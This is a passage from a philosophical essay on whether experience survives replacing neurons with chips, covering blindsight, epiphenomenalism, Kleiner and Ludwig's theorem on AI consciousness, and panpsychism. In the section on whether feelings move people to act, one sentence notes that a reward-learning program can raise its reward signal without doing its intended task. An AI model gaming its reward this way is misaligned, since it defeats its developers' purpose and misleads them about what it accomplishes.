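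Or qualia may do causal work that the physical properties of neurons do not account for. Suppose the look of red makes a certain neuron fire five milliseconds earlier than its chemistry alone would. A chip designed from the chemistry alone would fire too late, as thesis (c) predicts. But engineers could instead record living neurons and fit their circuits to the recordings, as Abu-Hassan's team did with rat cells. Their data would include the earlier firing time, so their chip would fire on time. Designers therefore have to copy the effects of qualia, but they don't have to know what causes those effects. These engineers would fail only if the effects followed no rule that a device could reproduce.

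### A missing function would show

If thesis (c) is about behaviour or processing, it is hard to reconcile with thesis (b)'s claim that no observation can settle what the patient experiences, because her doctors should be able to detect any missing function. They could time her as she sorts wool, test her when she is tired, and record the signals at the edges of the chip. The theses are easier to reconcile if (c) is about value, since the patient could lose something valuable without anyone finding out, but in that case her brain did not need it in order to work.

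A defender of both theses might fairly reply that doctors could detect a deficit without learning its cause. Suppose the patient now takes half a second longer to sort the wool. The loss of red might have slowed her down, but so might a chip that does not respond to nitric oxide. The engineers add a sensor for the gas, and the delay disappears. Someone could still claim that the repair brought back the red, and that the red made her faster. The engineers have no way to test this claim. They would have to restore the red without changing anything physical, or make the same physical repair without restoring the red, and know that they had succeeded.

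Even a persistent deficit would not prove thesis (c). If twenty chips failed, each a closer copy than the last, and a graft of living cells then succeeded, the doctors would have good evidence that living cells do something the chips do not. But they would have no particular reason to think that qualia were responsible, since the cells might contain an undiscovered physical process. This result would let the defender keep thesis (b), but it would give her no evidence for the part of thesis (c) that mentions qualia.

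### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

The patient says that a tomato looks red. Suppose neuroscientists trace her words back from her throat muscles, through the language areas and the chip, to the light entering her eyes, and ordinary physics explains every step. Their explanation never mentions a felt quality, yet she was talking about one. It seems strange that the look of red should play no part in explaining why she says that something looks red. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgement. It also arises for people with healthy brains, including philosophers, since a zombie Chalmers would write the same books about the hard problem.

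If the look of red has no influence on the judgement "I am seeing red", it is unclear why anyone should trust the judgement. Chalmers answers that acquaintance with an experience can justify a judgement about it even if the experience did not cause the judgement. An epiphenomenalist can add that experience and words match because the same brain activity causes both, just as falling air pressure moves a barometer and brings a storm. But if the laws of nature had paired that activity with the look of blue, or with no experience at all, the patient would have said the same thing.

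Functionalists deny that the neuroscientists left anything out. If the look of red is one of the brain states the neuroscientists traced, they described it without using its everyday name. Illusionists, who think we merely seem to have qualia, need to explain only the judgement. Anyone who rejects both views must either accept that qualia contribute nothing to what we say about them or deny that ordinary physics fully explains what we say.

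In *On the causal efficacy of qualia*, Adam Brownstein argues against epiphenomenalism, the view that experience never affects matter. People write down facts about their experience, such as that the ocean looks blue to them, and he asks how this information could get onto the page if that were so. He imagines a remote island where everyone has been a zombie, a person without qualia, from birth. If epiphenomenalism is true, the islanders should come to describe colours and sensations as we do. Brownstein finds this extremely unlikely and concludes that they would not develop such talk.

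But the islanders could have ordinary reasons to talk this way. Their brains sort surfaces by colour without keeping a record of how they do it, so an islander who wonders how she knows that a tomato is red can only answer that it just looks red. Brownstein assumes that only qualia could give rise to such remarks, which is what he needs to prove. To explain the remarks, he suggests that qualia influence which of the outcomes allowed by quantum mechanics occur in the brain. This would mean that the Born rule, which physicists use to calculate the probabilities of quantum outcomes, is not strictly correct. He argues for this from thought experiments, without any measurement that departs from the rule.

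In Brownstein's version of the patient's operation, the circuit that replaces the colour region is not conscious. When someone shows the patient a red object and a green one and asks which is green, she chooses correctly. But she no longer sees colours in her mind's eye, so Brownstein says she must be relying on something like a gut feeling. He argues that people know when they are relying on a gut feeling, and that she would therefore behave differently from before. That contradicts the assumption that the circuit preserves her behaviour, and he takes the contradiction as evidence that qualia have effects.

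Brownstein gets his contradiction by changing the case halfway through. If the circuit sends all the usual signals, those signals also reach the parts of her brain that work out why she made her choice, so she will say she chose the object because it looked green. If she says she was guessing, the circuit is not doing everything the region did. Epiphenomenalists can accept the case with the perfect circuit as long as they also accept that people do not always know when they are guessing.

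### Blindsight

Some real people do choose correctly while insisting that they are guessing. They have damage to the primary visual cortex, the cortex's main entry point for visual signals, and say that they are blind in part of their visual field. Yet they can answer some questions about what is there, an ability called blindsight. The best-studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident when he was eight. Phillips reports in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that GY says he has lost all the vision to his right, and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. But in some tests he was right almost 100 per cent of the time about which way something on that side was moving.

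If GY experiences nothing on his right, then people can discriminate movement without qualia, which counts against thesis (c) for that ability. But his two sides also differ in other ways, and these differences are some of the best evidence that experience does something. In 2011 Persaud and colleagues showed him weaker images on his good side, so that he was equally accurate on both. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, report that he said he was aware of the image 43 per cent of the time on his good side and 3 per cent of the time on his blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, but he was worse at telling which of them were right.

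*The nature of blindsight* describes a task in which GY had to give the opposite of the correct answer, such as "right" when an arrow pointed left. He could do the ordinary version without awareness, but he did no better than chance on the reversed one. Perhaps he could act on the information only fairly automatically. Another patient, TN, whose primary visual cortex is damaged on both sides, walked around obstacles in a long corridor without seeing them. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry point out that he still needed a guide in everyday life, even after researchers told him what he could do. They think he was unwilling to try because he lacked conscious visual experience.

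Phillips thinks these patients do have experience, but see poorly and are too cautious to call it seeing. Suppose, for illustration, that a flash produces an average signal of 2 units in a patient's visual system and no flash produces 0, with random noise of standard deviation 1 added each time. If she says "I saw it" only when the signal is above 4, she will report about 2 per cent of the flashes. If researchers instead ask which of two moments contained the flash, she only has to pick the stronger signal, and she will be right about 92 per cent of the time. The gap between the two scores comes from her high standard for saying "I saw it", though it could be mistaken for evidence of excellent unconscious vision.

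Evidence from other patients gives Phillips some support. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, GR, but a further experiment suggested that GR's ability did not reflect unconscious vision. GY himself is sometimes aware of movement on his blind side. According to *Area V5*, he was aware of fast, high-contrast movement, and he could not discriminate the slow movement he was unaware of.

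Michel and Lau accept that GY sees some fast movement and base their case on faint images that move slowly or not at all. They argue that general caution cannot explain his results, because a cautious man would also have bet less on his blind side. They also dispute Phillips's use of *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016), which tested a patient called SL on features such as colour and orientation. According to Michel and Lau, SL reported awareness more than half the time but performed at chance in four of five tasks, so her reports do not show that awareness was guiding her answers. The betting result seems hard to explain by caution alone, but Phillips could still be right that GY has some faint experience, perhaps one so unlike ordinary vision that he does not count it as seeing.

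Even if blindsight is wholly unconscious, it gives thesis (c) little support, because GY lost more than his experience. He also lost a large area of cortex and all the processing it did, which could explain both his difficulty with the reversed arrows and his lack of experience. Scientists have also found unconscious examples of many of the things consciousness is supposed to do. *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness* lists decision-making, learning and working memory among them, and concludes that nobody can yet say whether unconscious processes could do everything on the list.

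*In Situ Representations and Access Consciousness in Neural Blackboard or Workspace Architectures* describes a case, imagined by Michael Cohen and Dennett, that is roughly the reverse of blindsight. A person's colour area receives its normal signals but can send none to the rest of the brain. When she looks at a red apple, she says that it is colourless, and its colour stirs no feelings in her. Yet some theories imply that she still experiences red, because her colour area is as active as ever. If so, the experience has no effect on what she says or does, and it is hard to believe that it has much value to her.

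### Whether feelings move people to act

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry think that experience has a function because people value it. A drip can supply all the nutrients a patient needs, but even an unpalatable hospital meal has something the drip lacks. People prefer one wine to another with the same number of calories, and some risk their lives parachuting off cliffs for the thrill. Felt value may also help us compare very different things, such as a walk with friends and an evening with a book. *Consciousness at sea* describes similar ideas in the work of Jonathan Birch and Walter Veit, who think that pleasure and pain evolved to guide animals' choices.

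Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry describe their paper as mostly discussion and informed speculation. The weakest step in their argument is from the value of experience to its function. Siewert's offer cannot support this step. Someone who refuses to become a zombie knows that the zombie would behave exactly as she would have done, so she must value experience for some reason other than its effects on her behaviour. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also write that zombies would have no motivation to do anything, but the terms of the offer rule that out. And they accept that unconscious systems can assign values to things and act on them.

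A follow-up paper, *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025), offers more evidence. People with pain asymbolia can feel where an injury is but do not mind it, and they fail to protect themselves. Experiments by Skora and colleagues suggest that people learn which actions bring rewards only when they are aware of the relevant cues. But in both cases the brain's processing changes along with the experience. Damage that stops pain from feeling awful also changes what the brain does with the pain signal, and an unnoticed cue usually affects the brain less.

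Moncoucy and colleagues concede that unconscious systems could in principle signal value, but answer that people come to pursue experiences for their own sake, even when the experiences no longer indicate anything useful. Someone who keeps eating sweets after she has had enough calories wants the sweetness and isn't trying to stimulate her opioid receptors. This explains her motive well, but it does not show that the felt quality has any effect beyond that of the accompanying brain state. A computer program that learns from rewards can also find ways to increase its reward signal without doing the task its programmers intended.

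Suppose the patient with the chip used to paint because she loved strong reds. If Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry are right that feelings move people to act, losing the look of red should take away much of her desire to paint. But if the chip is perfect, she will go on buying red paint and saying how much she loves it. If she loses interest, her doctors should suspect that the chip is sending the wrong signals to the brain areas that handle pleasure.

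### A theorem about verified chips

In *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) call consciousness dynamically relevant if conscious systems change over time differently from how a theory that leaves out consciousness would predict. They compare this to the load in a car. A theory that ignores a heavy box in the boot may wrongly predict that the car will stay upright when it swerves, so the load is dynamically relevant, while the colour of the seats is not. They present a theorem that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems that run on today's processors are not conscious.

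For any theory that leaves out consciousness, let *p* be the sequence of states that it predicts for a system, and *a* the sequence that actually occurs, described in the theory's terms. If consciousness is dynamically relevant with respect to that theory, then

if the system is conscious, *a* ≠ *p*

Manufacturers check a processor's design before production and test the finished chips afterwards, to make sure that they compute exactly what the specification says. If the theory is the computational one in the specification, these checks ensure that

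*a* = *p*

and it follows that the system is not conscious.

Consciousness might instead act at a deeper level, for example by nudging electrons inside a transistor without changing the result of any computation. The manufacturers' checks would not prevent this. To handle this case, Kleiner and Ludwig assume that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. Then if a system with nudged electrons is conscious, so is one that does the same computation with electrons that behave exactly as quantum theory predicts. But no system that behaves exactly as quantum theory predicts can be conscious if consciousness is dynamically relevant at that level, and this contradiction completes the proof.

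Someone who thinks consciousness depends on hardware, as supporters of integrated information theory do, can reject the assumption about computation. Others may object that real chips make mistakes. Kleiner and Ludwig reply that these mistakes are mostly random, whereas they would expect the effects of consciousness to be systematic.

Their main premise, that consciousness is dynamically relevant, is more doubtful. They say they have not established it and aim only to show that it is plausible. (An earlier version, *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023), called the reason for accepting it "very good, if not compelling".) They argue that experiments on consciousness may make sense only if people's reports depend on what they experience. A functionalist can agree without expecting any departure from physics. If seeing red is a kind of brain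 activity, the reports depend on it, and physics can predict both. But the proof requires consciousness to make a difference at the most fundamental level of description, which for practical purposes Kleiner and Ludwig take to be quantum theory. Every conscious brain would then behave differently from what quantum theory predicts, and the argument about experiments gives no reason to believe that.

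Kleiner and Ludwig also conclude that if an AI system says it is conscious, it cannot be saying so *because* it is conscious. If consciousness is dynamically relevant, the system is not conscious, and if it is not dynamically relevant, consciousness did not cause the words. But in the second case, consciousness does not cause us to say that we are conscious either, which brings back the paradox of phenomenal judgement.

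The theorem does not imply that the patient's chip would fail. Suppose consciousness is dynamically relevant, and her living neurons depart from quantum theory whenever she sees red. If engineers had calculated the neurons' behaviour from quantum theory alone, their chip would send the wrong signals, and thesis (c) would be true of it. If they had programmed the chip to match recordings of living neurons, it would reproduce the departures, as long as these followed a rule that a program could compute. The chip would not be conscious, according to the theorem, but it would still do everything the rest of her brain needed.

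## How the hard problem bears on substitution

Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem describes chips that work perfectly but have no experience. Chalmers, however, argues that a patient whose whole brain had been replaced by silicon chips would still see red, as long as the chips preserved her functional organisation. He argues this even though he named the hard problem and thinks that no account of what a brain does can explain why it has experience.

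In *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997), a review of *The Conscious Mind*, Searle called this position "peculiar". He thought philosophers had turned to functionalism to avoid admitting that consciousness is irreducible, but Chalmers had accepted functionalism and then added irreducible consciousness to it.

### The strength of the laws and their shape

Chalmers can hold both that zombies are logically possible and that replacing brain parts with artificial ones would preserve experience. The possibility of zombies bears only on whether the laws connecting brains with experience could have been different, while replacement bears on which features of the brain matter under the actual laws. Similarly, a physicist can discover that gravity depends on mass and distance, and not on what the bodies are made of, without deciding whether it could have worked differently.

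Suppose the law connecting brains with experience is that any system with a certain organisation sees red. If this law is additional to physics, there is no contradiction in a zombie world that has the same particles as ours in the same places but lacks the law. In our world the law does hold, and because it depends only on organisation, a system made of chips would see red if it had the same organisation as one made of cells that does.

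A biological naturalist might propose a different law: a system sees red only if it has that organisation and consists of living tissue. Zombies are just as conceivable under this law, so their possibility gives us no reason to prefer either law and does not help us determine whether the patient with the chip sees red.

Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, says that people persistently confuse what consciousness is with which physical states produce it. A biological reductionist thinks that seeing red is a state of living tissue. A biological dualist thinks it is something further that only living tissue produces. They disagree about the nature of experience but agree that Robot has none. Functionalists can disagree about this in the same way while agreeing that Robot sees red.

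Chalmers calls his view nonreductive functionalism. It holds that functional organisation is enough for experience under the laws of nature, but that experience may still be something more than organisation. He explained the difference in a further reply to Searle. Property dualists think that experience is a nonphysical property of physical things, and nearly all of them accept that two people with identical brains have identical experiences. They can accept this without thinking that the experience *is* the brain state. In the same way, Chalmers says, someone can accept that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences without thinking that experience is organisation.

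The replacement arguments cannot prove that functional organisation logically guarantees consciousness. In a zombie world, Dave, Joe and Robot all lack experience. Nobody's colours fade there, and no conscious person is wrong about his own mind, so the series of cases from Dave to Robot contains nothing implausible. The arguments work only if Dave is conscious, which is a fact about our world and not a truth of logic. Even a proof that fading qualia are contradictory would show only that if Dave is conscious, so is Robot.

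Zombies might also be impossible. *Zombies! Zombies?* points out that failing to see a contradiction doesn't show that there is none, just as nobody can settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by glancing at it. If someone found a contradiction in the idea of a zombie, Chalmers would lose a main argument for dualism, but he could keep both replacement arguments, because neither uses zombies as a premise.

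### What survival would explain

If everyone agreed that the patient still sees red, we would have learned something about where to look for an explanation. If aspirin works equally well as a tablet and as a powder, a chemist can stop studying the binder that holds the tablet together, but she still has to find out how aspirin relieves pain. Similarly, if experience survives replacement by silicon, researchers can stop looking for redness in glutamate, but they still have to explain why the remaining organisation is accompanied by any experience.

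Searle objected to Chalmers that even a perfect match between organisation and consciousness would not explain how organisation causes feeling. Chalmers agrees that work remains, since his principle doesn't specify which kinds of organisation produce experience, or which experience each kind produces. He also doesn't consider the principle a fundamental law, and hopes that a deeper theory will one day imply it.

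The hard problem would also remain if the patient had lost her experience of colour, since we could still ask why a certain state of living tissue is accompanied by an experience of red. Anyone who accepts the hard problem can therefore accept thesis (a) on its "why" reading, whatever the outcome of the operation.

In his reply to Searle, Chalmers said that his dualism and his functionalism are not in tension, because dualism is neutral about which physical systems support consciousness. That seems right. He added that one might find more tension in a dualist who thought consciousness was specifically biological, which is harder to justify. But if dualism is neutral, it leaves room for a law linking consciousness to living tissue, and any objection to that law has to come from something other than dualism, such as the replacement arguments.

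### The problem of other minds

Before the operation, the patient's doctor could not check whether tomatoes looked to her as they look to him, or whether they looked any way to her at all. Chalmers grants that nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. So the chip did not create the doctor's difficulty in verifying her experience from outside.

In ordinary life, a surgeon reasonably ignores the problem of knowing whether other people are conscious, because his patient's brain resembles his own in every way that seems likely to matter. After he replaces part of her brain with an artificial one, only some of those similarities remain. Substitution therefore exposes an old problem and makes part of it practical, since a surgeon might have to choose between a chip and a graft of living cells.

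The problem of other minds is still different from the hard problem. If the doctor somehow knew for certain what each of his patients was experiencing, he could say whether the chip had worked, but he might have no idea why any brain is conscious, which is the hard problem. If someone solved the hard problem by showing how experience follows from the physical facts, the doctor could use a complete description of the patient's brain to work out whether she sees red.

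### Five views of Joe and Robot

The main theories of mind disagree about Joe, whose brain is half silicon, and Robot, whose brain is entirely silicon. In this comparison, both are perfect functional isomorphs of Dave.

| View | Joe | Robot | What remains to explain once we know all the functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive functionalism | sees red as Dave does | sees red as Dave does | nothing about experience itself |
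| Nonreductive functionalism | sees red as Dave does | sees red as Dave does | why this organisation comes with experience |
| Biological naturalism: Searle | may be losing his experience | has none, unless the chips have the brain's power to cause it | how the brain causes experience |
| Biological naturalism: Block | may be wrong about a reduced experience | may have none, if the chips lack the right mechanisms | which biological mechanisms matter, and why |
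| Biological naturalism: Seth | unclear, because he is partly alive | has none, if the brain itself must be alive | how experience depends on life |
| Panpsychism | depends on how simple experiences combine | depends on how simple experiences combine | how they combine |
| Illusionism | seems to himself to have qualia, as Dave does | seems to himself to have qualia, as Dave does | why brains produce this impression |

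Reductive functionalists such as David Lewis and David Armstrong held that mental states are, by definition, states apt to cause certain behaviour. As Pelczar describes their view, we can know this connection just by thinking about it. Once they knew Robot's functional states, they would not wonder whether he was in pain, just as they would not wonder whether a bachelor was married. Searle finds this view incredible because it implies that these states are pain rather than causes of pain.

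Other physicalists admit that a question *seems* to remain and try to explain why. In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet defend the idea that we have special concepts for our own experiences, which make an ordinary physical fact look like a further one. A man with amnesia could read a complete biography of himself without realising that it was about him. Even with every fact about his life in front of him, he would lack the connection between the name in the book and the word "I". On this view, the patient's thought "it looks like *this*" and her neuroscientist's description could also be about the same state. The strategy doesn't settle whether that state is functional or biological, so a physicalist who uses it still has to decide about Robot.

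**Biological naturalism.** In his 1997 exchange with Chalmers, Searle wrote that if we can build an artificial heart that pumps blood, we might in principle build an artificial brain that causes consciousness. The artificial brain would need causal powers at least equal to the minimum that lets a living brain cause consciousness, just as a diesel engine needs enough power to drive a car as fast as the petrol engine it replaces. People often take Searle to have said instead that only living tissue could be conscious.

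Nobody can yet measure whether something has the power to cause consciousness. In *Response to Searle* (1997), Chalmers complained that Searle's requirement of the "right" causal powers was true but trivial, since these turn out to be whatever powers produce consciousness. Searle answered that scientists should first find out how living brains produce it, in terms of synapses, ion channels and the like, and could look for more general principles afterwards. That is sensible advice about research, but until someone has followed it, Searle's view doesn't imply that the patient's chip lacks the right powers.

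Block's and Seth's versions are a little more specific about what might be missing. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block argues that every computation in the brain ultimately depends on processes that are not themselves computations, and that the biological ones may be necessary for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth sets out his view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, summarises it as the claim that consciousness is inseparable from life. This claim is hard to apply to neural substitution, because Dave's silicon brain is still in a living body even after surgeons have replaced his last neuron.

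In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes biological naturalists who doubt that computers could ever match an animal's broad abilities from those, perhaps including Searle, who think a computer might match them and still not be conscious. He puts the burden of proof on the second group because they have to deny that consciousness is an important *psychological* property.

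Searle also denies that the hard problem leads to dualism. He says we can imagine a world with our physics and no consciousness, but only by changing the laws of nature, and if we may do that, we can imagine flying pigs too. Chalmers replied that a world with flying pigs differs physically from ours because it has pig-shaped collections of particles high above the ground, whereas in a zombie world every particle is where it is in ours. Searle answered that if consciousness is a physical feature of brains, removing it is also a physical change.

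Chalmers's argument seems stronger here. He stipulates only the facts and laws about particles and fields, and these determine where the pigs are. Searle would have to either derive consciousness from them too or add a law that brains cause consciousness, and Chalmers himself recommends adding it. A physicalist could reply that consciousness is identical with a brain process and that only research can reveal this, just as chemists discovered that water is H2O. That reply is hard for Searle to give, because he insists that consciousness is irreducible.

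**Panpsychism.** Panpsychists think that the fundamental constituents of matter have experiences, or at least have some property from which experience can arise. Physics describes how an electron behaves but not what it is in itself, and many panpsychists suggest that experience is part of what it is in itself. Chalmers (2013) presents the view as a synthesis of materialism and dualism, because it makes experience part of what physical things are but not reducible to physical structure. The view's main difficulty, which he discusses in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, is explaining how the experiences of quarks and photons could combine into a human being's experience.

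Without a solution to that problem, a panpsychist can't say much about Joe or Robot. Even if Robot's particles all have experiences, Robot as a whole might have none, just as a crowd of people with headaches doesn't have a headache of its own. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) mentions a possible version of panpsychism on which only things made of carbon have the right inner nature. That would exclude Robot, but carbon and silicon atoms consist of the same kinds of particles, so supporters of this version would have to explain why those particles have the right inner nature when they form carbon but not when they form silicon.

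**Illusionism.** Illusionists think that the patient never had qualia, only a strong impression of having them. If the impression is a functional state, a perfect chip preserves it. Illusionists replace the hard problem with what Chalmers calls the meta-problem of explaining why people *think* there is a hard problem. The explanation would apply to Robot too, since he is as puzzled by the look of red as Dave is. Astral Codex Ten's *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* similarly argues that beings without experience would still talk about the mysterious redness of red.

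A solution to the meta-problem could undermine belief in qualia. We can explain why people believe in the Moon only by mentioning the Moon, because its light reaches their eyes. If we could fully explain belief in qualia without mentioning qualia, the belief would start to look like an accident of how brains work. Chalmers, quoted in a handout from the Oxford Philosophical Society, answers that his belief also rests on direct evidence, which a zombie lacks. An illusionist will point out that a zombie would give the same answer.

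### Sebastián's argument against combining the views

Some philosophers are attracted to both panpsychism and organisational invariance. Sebastián argues in *What Panpsychists Should Reject* that they should give up one, because the reasons for each undermine the reasons for the other.

He starts with why someone might become a panpsychist. Let *P* be all the truths of microphysics and *Q* a truth about experience, such as "there is pain". The argument runs as follows:

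1. Nobody can rule out "*P* and not *Q*" by reasoning alone.
2. If so, there is a possible world that fits this description.
3. If there is such a world, then either a world could duplicate ours physically and lack pain, or panpsychism is true.
4. If a world could duplicate ours physically and lack pain, materialism is false.

So either materialism is false or panpsychism is true. Panpsychism blocks the argument at the third step. The particles in the painless world behave like ours, so they fit the description in *P*. But because their inner nature differs, that world is not a real duplicate of ours. A panpsychist can therefore accept that zombies are conceivable without treating experience as something extra that has no effects.

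Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons with parts that have the same pattern of cause and effect. If she has no experience afterwards, or a different one, organisational invariance is false. If her experience is the same, the inner nature of matter does not seem to affect it, because the new parts could be transistors, vacuum tubes or even people, with completely different numbers and arrangements of particles.

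A panpsychist might answer that the inner nature of matter determines only *whether* there is experience, while organisation determines *which* experience. Sebastián replies that this revives the original problem. If the inner nature of our particles doesn't determine which experiences people have, there could be a world with exactly our particles, inner nature included, where ripe tomatoes look blue. Materialism would then be false, and panpsychism would lose the advantage that made it appealing.

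His other argument uses a world with two kinds of fundamental entity, which might be called bright and dark particles. They behave identically, but only bright particles can give rise to experience. Marta's brain consists of bright particles, and she has a terrible headache. Surgeons install a switch that toggles between the circuit responsible for her pain and a copy made of dark particles. When they flip it, the pain stops, but Marta notices no difference. Anyone who finds Dave's dancing colours absurd should find this absurd too. Yet no physicist could discover whether our own world contains dark particles, so a panpsychist who allows for them isn't justified in assuming that such things don't happen here.

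Sebastián also reports why the dancing qualia argument no longer persuades Chalmers. Chalmers said in a discussion that dancing qualia require only momentary errors, which the massive switching in the brain at that moment could explain, whereas fading qualia require huge errors that persist. He had already conceded in print, after considering research on change blindness, that the dancing qualia argument is "something less than a reductio". Sebastián therefore adapts his case by leaving the dark circuit connected, so that Marta goes on believing indefinitely that she has a severe headache.

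Chalmers could avoid the conflict by giving up panpsychism. He told Searle that he was agnostic about it, and that one can accept both property dualism and nonreductive functionalism while rejecting panpsychism.

He could also say that we have no reason to believe in dark particles. A world with one kind of particle is simpler than a world with two kinds that no experiment can tell apart. Sebastián anticipates this reply and compares the situation to Hume's problem of induction. Someone who asks whether the laws of nature will hold tomorrow can't take past sunrises as an answer, and Sebastián thinks that someone who takes panpsychism seriously likewise can't dismiss a world with dark particles as implausible. But physicists rely on simple laws without having answered Hume, and a panpsychist seems entitled to do the same. Marta's case shows that she can't prove her world is uniform, but it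 doesn't show that she has no grounds for thinking it is.

The argument about replacement parts is more troublesome for panpsychists. A panpsychist who accepts organisational invariance needs a rule by which very different arrangements of particles combine into the same experience of red. If the rule is a further law of nature, she has the same kind of extra law as a dualist, and so has little reason to prefer panpsychism to dualism. If it follows necessarily from the inner nature of the particles, she has to explain how, and nobody has yet solved the combination problem. Sebastián accepts that panpsychism and organisational invariance could both be true, but Chalmers can hold on to organisational invariance more comfortably as a dualist than as a panpsychist.

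### Trusting Joe's judgement

Another objection applies to dualists too. If zombies are conceivable, someone could make all of Dave's judgements without having any experience. Chalmers describes experience as "explanatorily superfluous", though he allows that it may have effects. Someone who believes this seems to have no reason to be surprised when Joe's judgements don't match his experiences.

Searle made a version of this objection in his exchange with Chalmers. He argued that when Chalmers says a person would notice a massive change in his experience, "notice" means only a process that leads to noticing *behaviour*. Chalmers was therefore assuming the point in dispute, that conscious noticing always accompanies this process.

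Chalmers can answer that he did argue for it in his reply about Searle's patient, who can't say that he is going blind. But that reply doesn't help with Joe, who forms no new beliefs and is simply wrong.

In Joe's case, Chalmers again needs to distinguish logical from nomological possibility. Judgement and experience might be logically independent but still reliably occur together under the laws of nature. If Dave has direct evidence of his own experience, he can also confirm that they occur together in his own case. One can therefore accept the hard problem and trust Joe without contradiction.

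However, Dave can confirm only that his judgements match his experience in a brain made of neurons. To apply this to Joe, Chalmers has to assume that they also match in silicon, which is what the argument was supposed to justify.

A reductive functionalist can more easily defend the assumption that experiences match judgements about them. She thinks both are parts of one functional system, so a brain that kept all of Dave's functions could not lose his experience and keep only his opinions about it. But she already believed that Robot was conscious, so she doesn't need the argument. People who think experience might be something beyond these functions do need it, but they have the least reason to assume that experiences and judgements match.

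A dualist could try to fill this gap with a theory about why the match exists. Saad describes "interpretationist" views, on which experience is distributed in whatever way best balances considerations such as simplicity and rationality. If something like this were true, experiences would tend to make sense of what people think and do, so Joe would be more likely to see bright red than a faded pink that he mistakes for it. Saad doubts that such considerations could determine every detail of what someone sees. They might still be enough to keep Joe's experience of the uniforms bright, but a dualist who relied on them would have to defend a much more ambitious theory than the fading qualia argument seemed to require.
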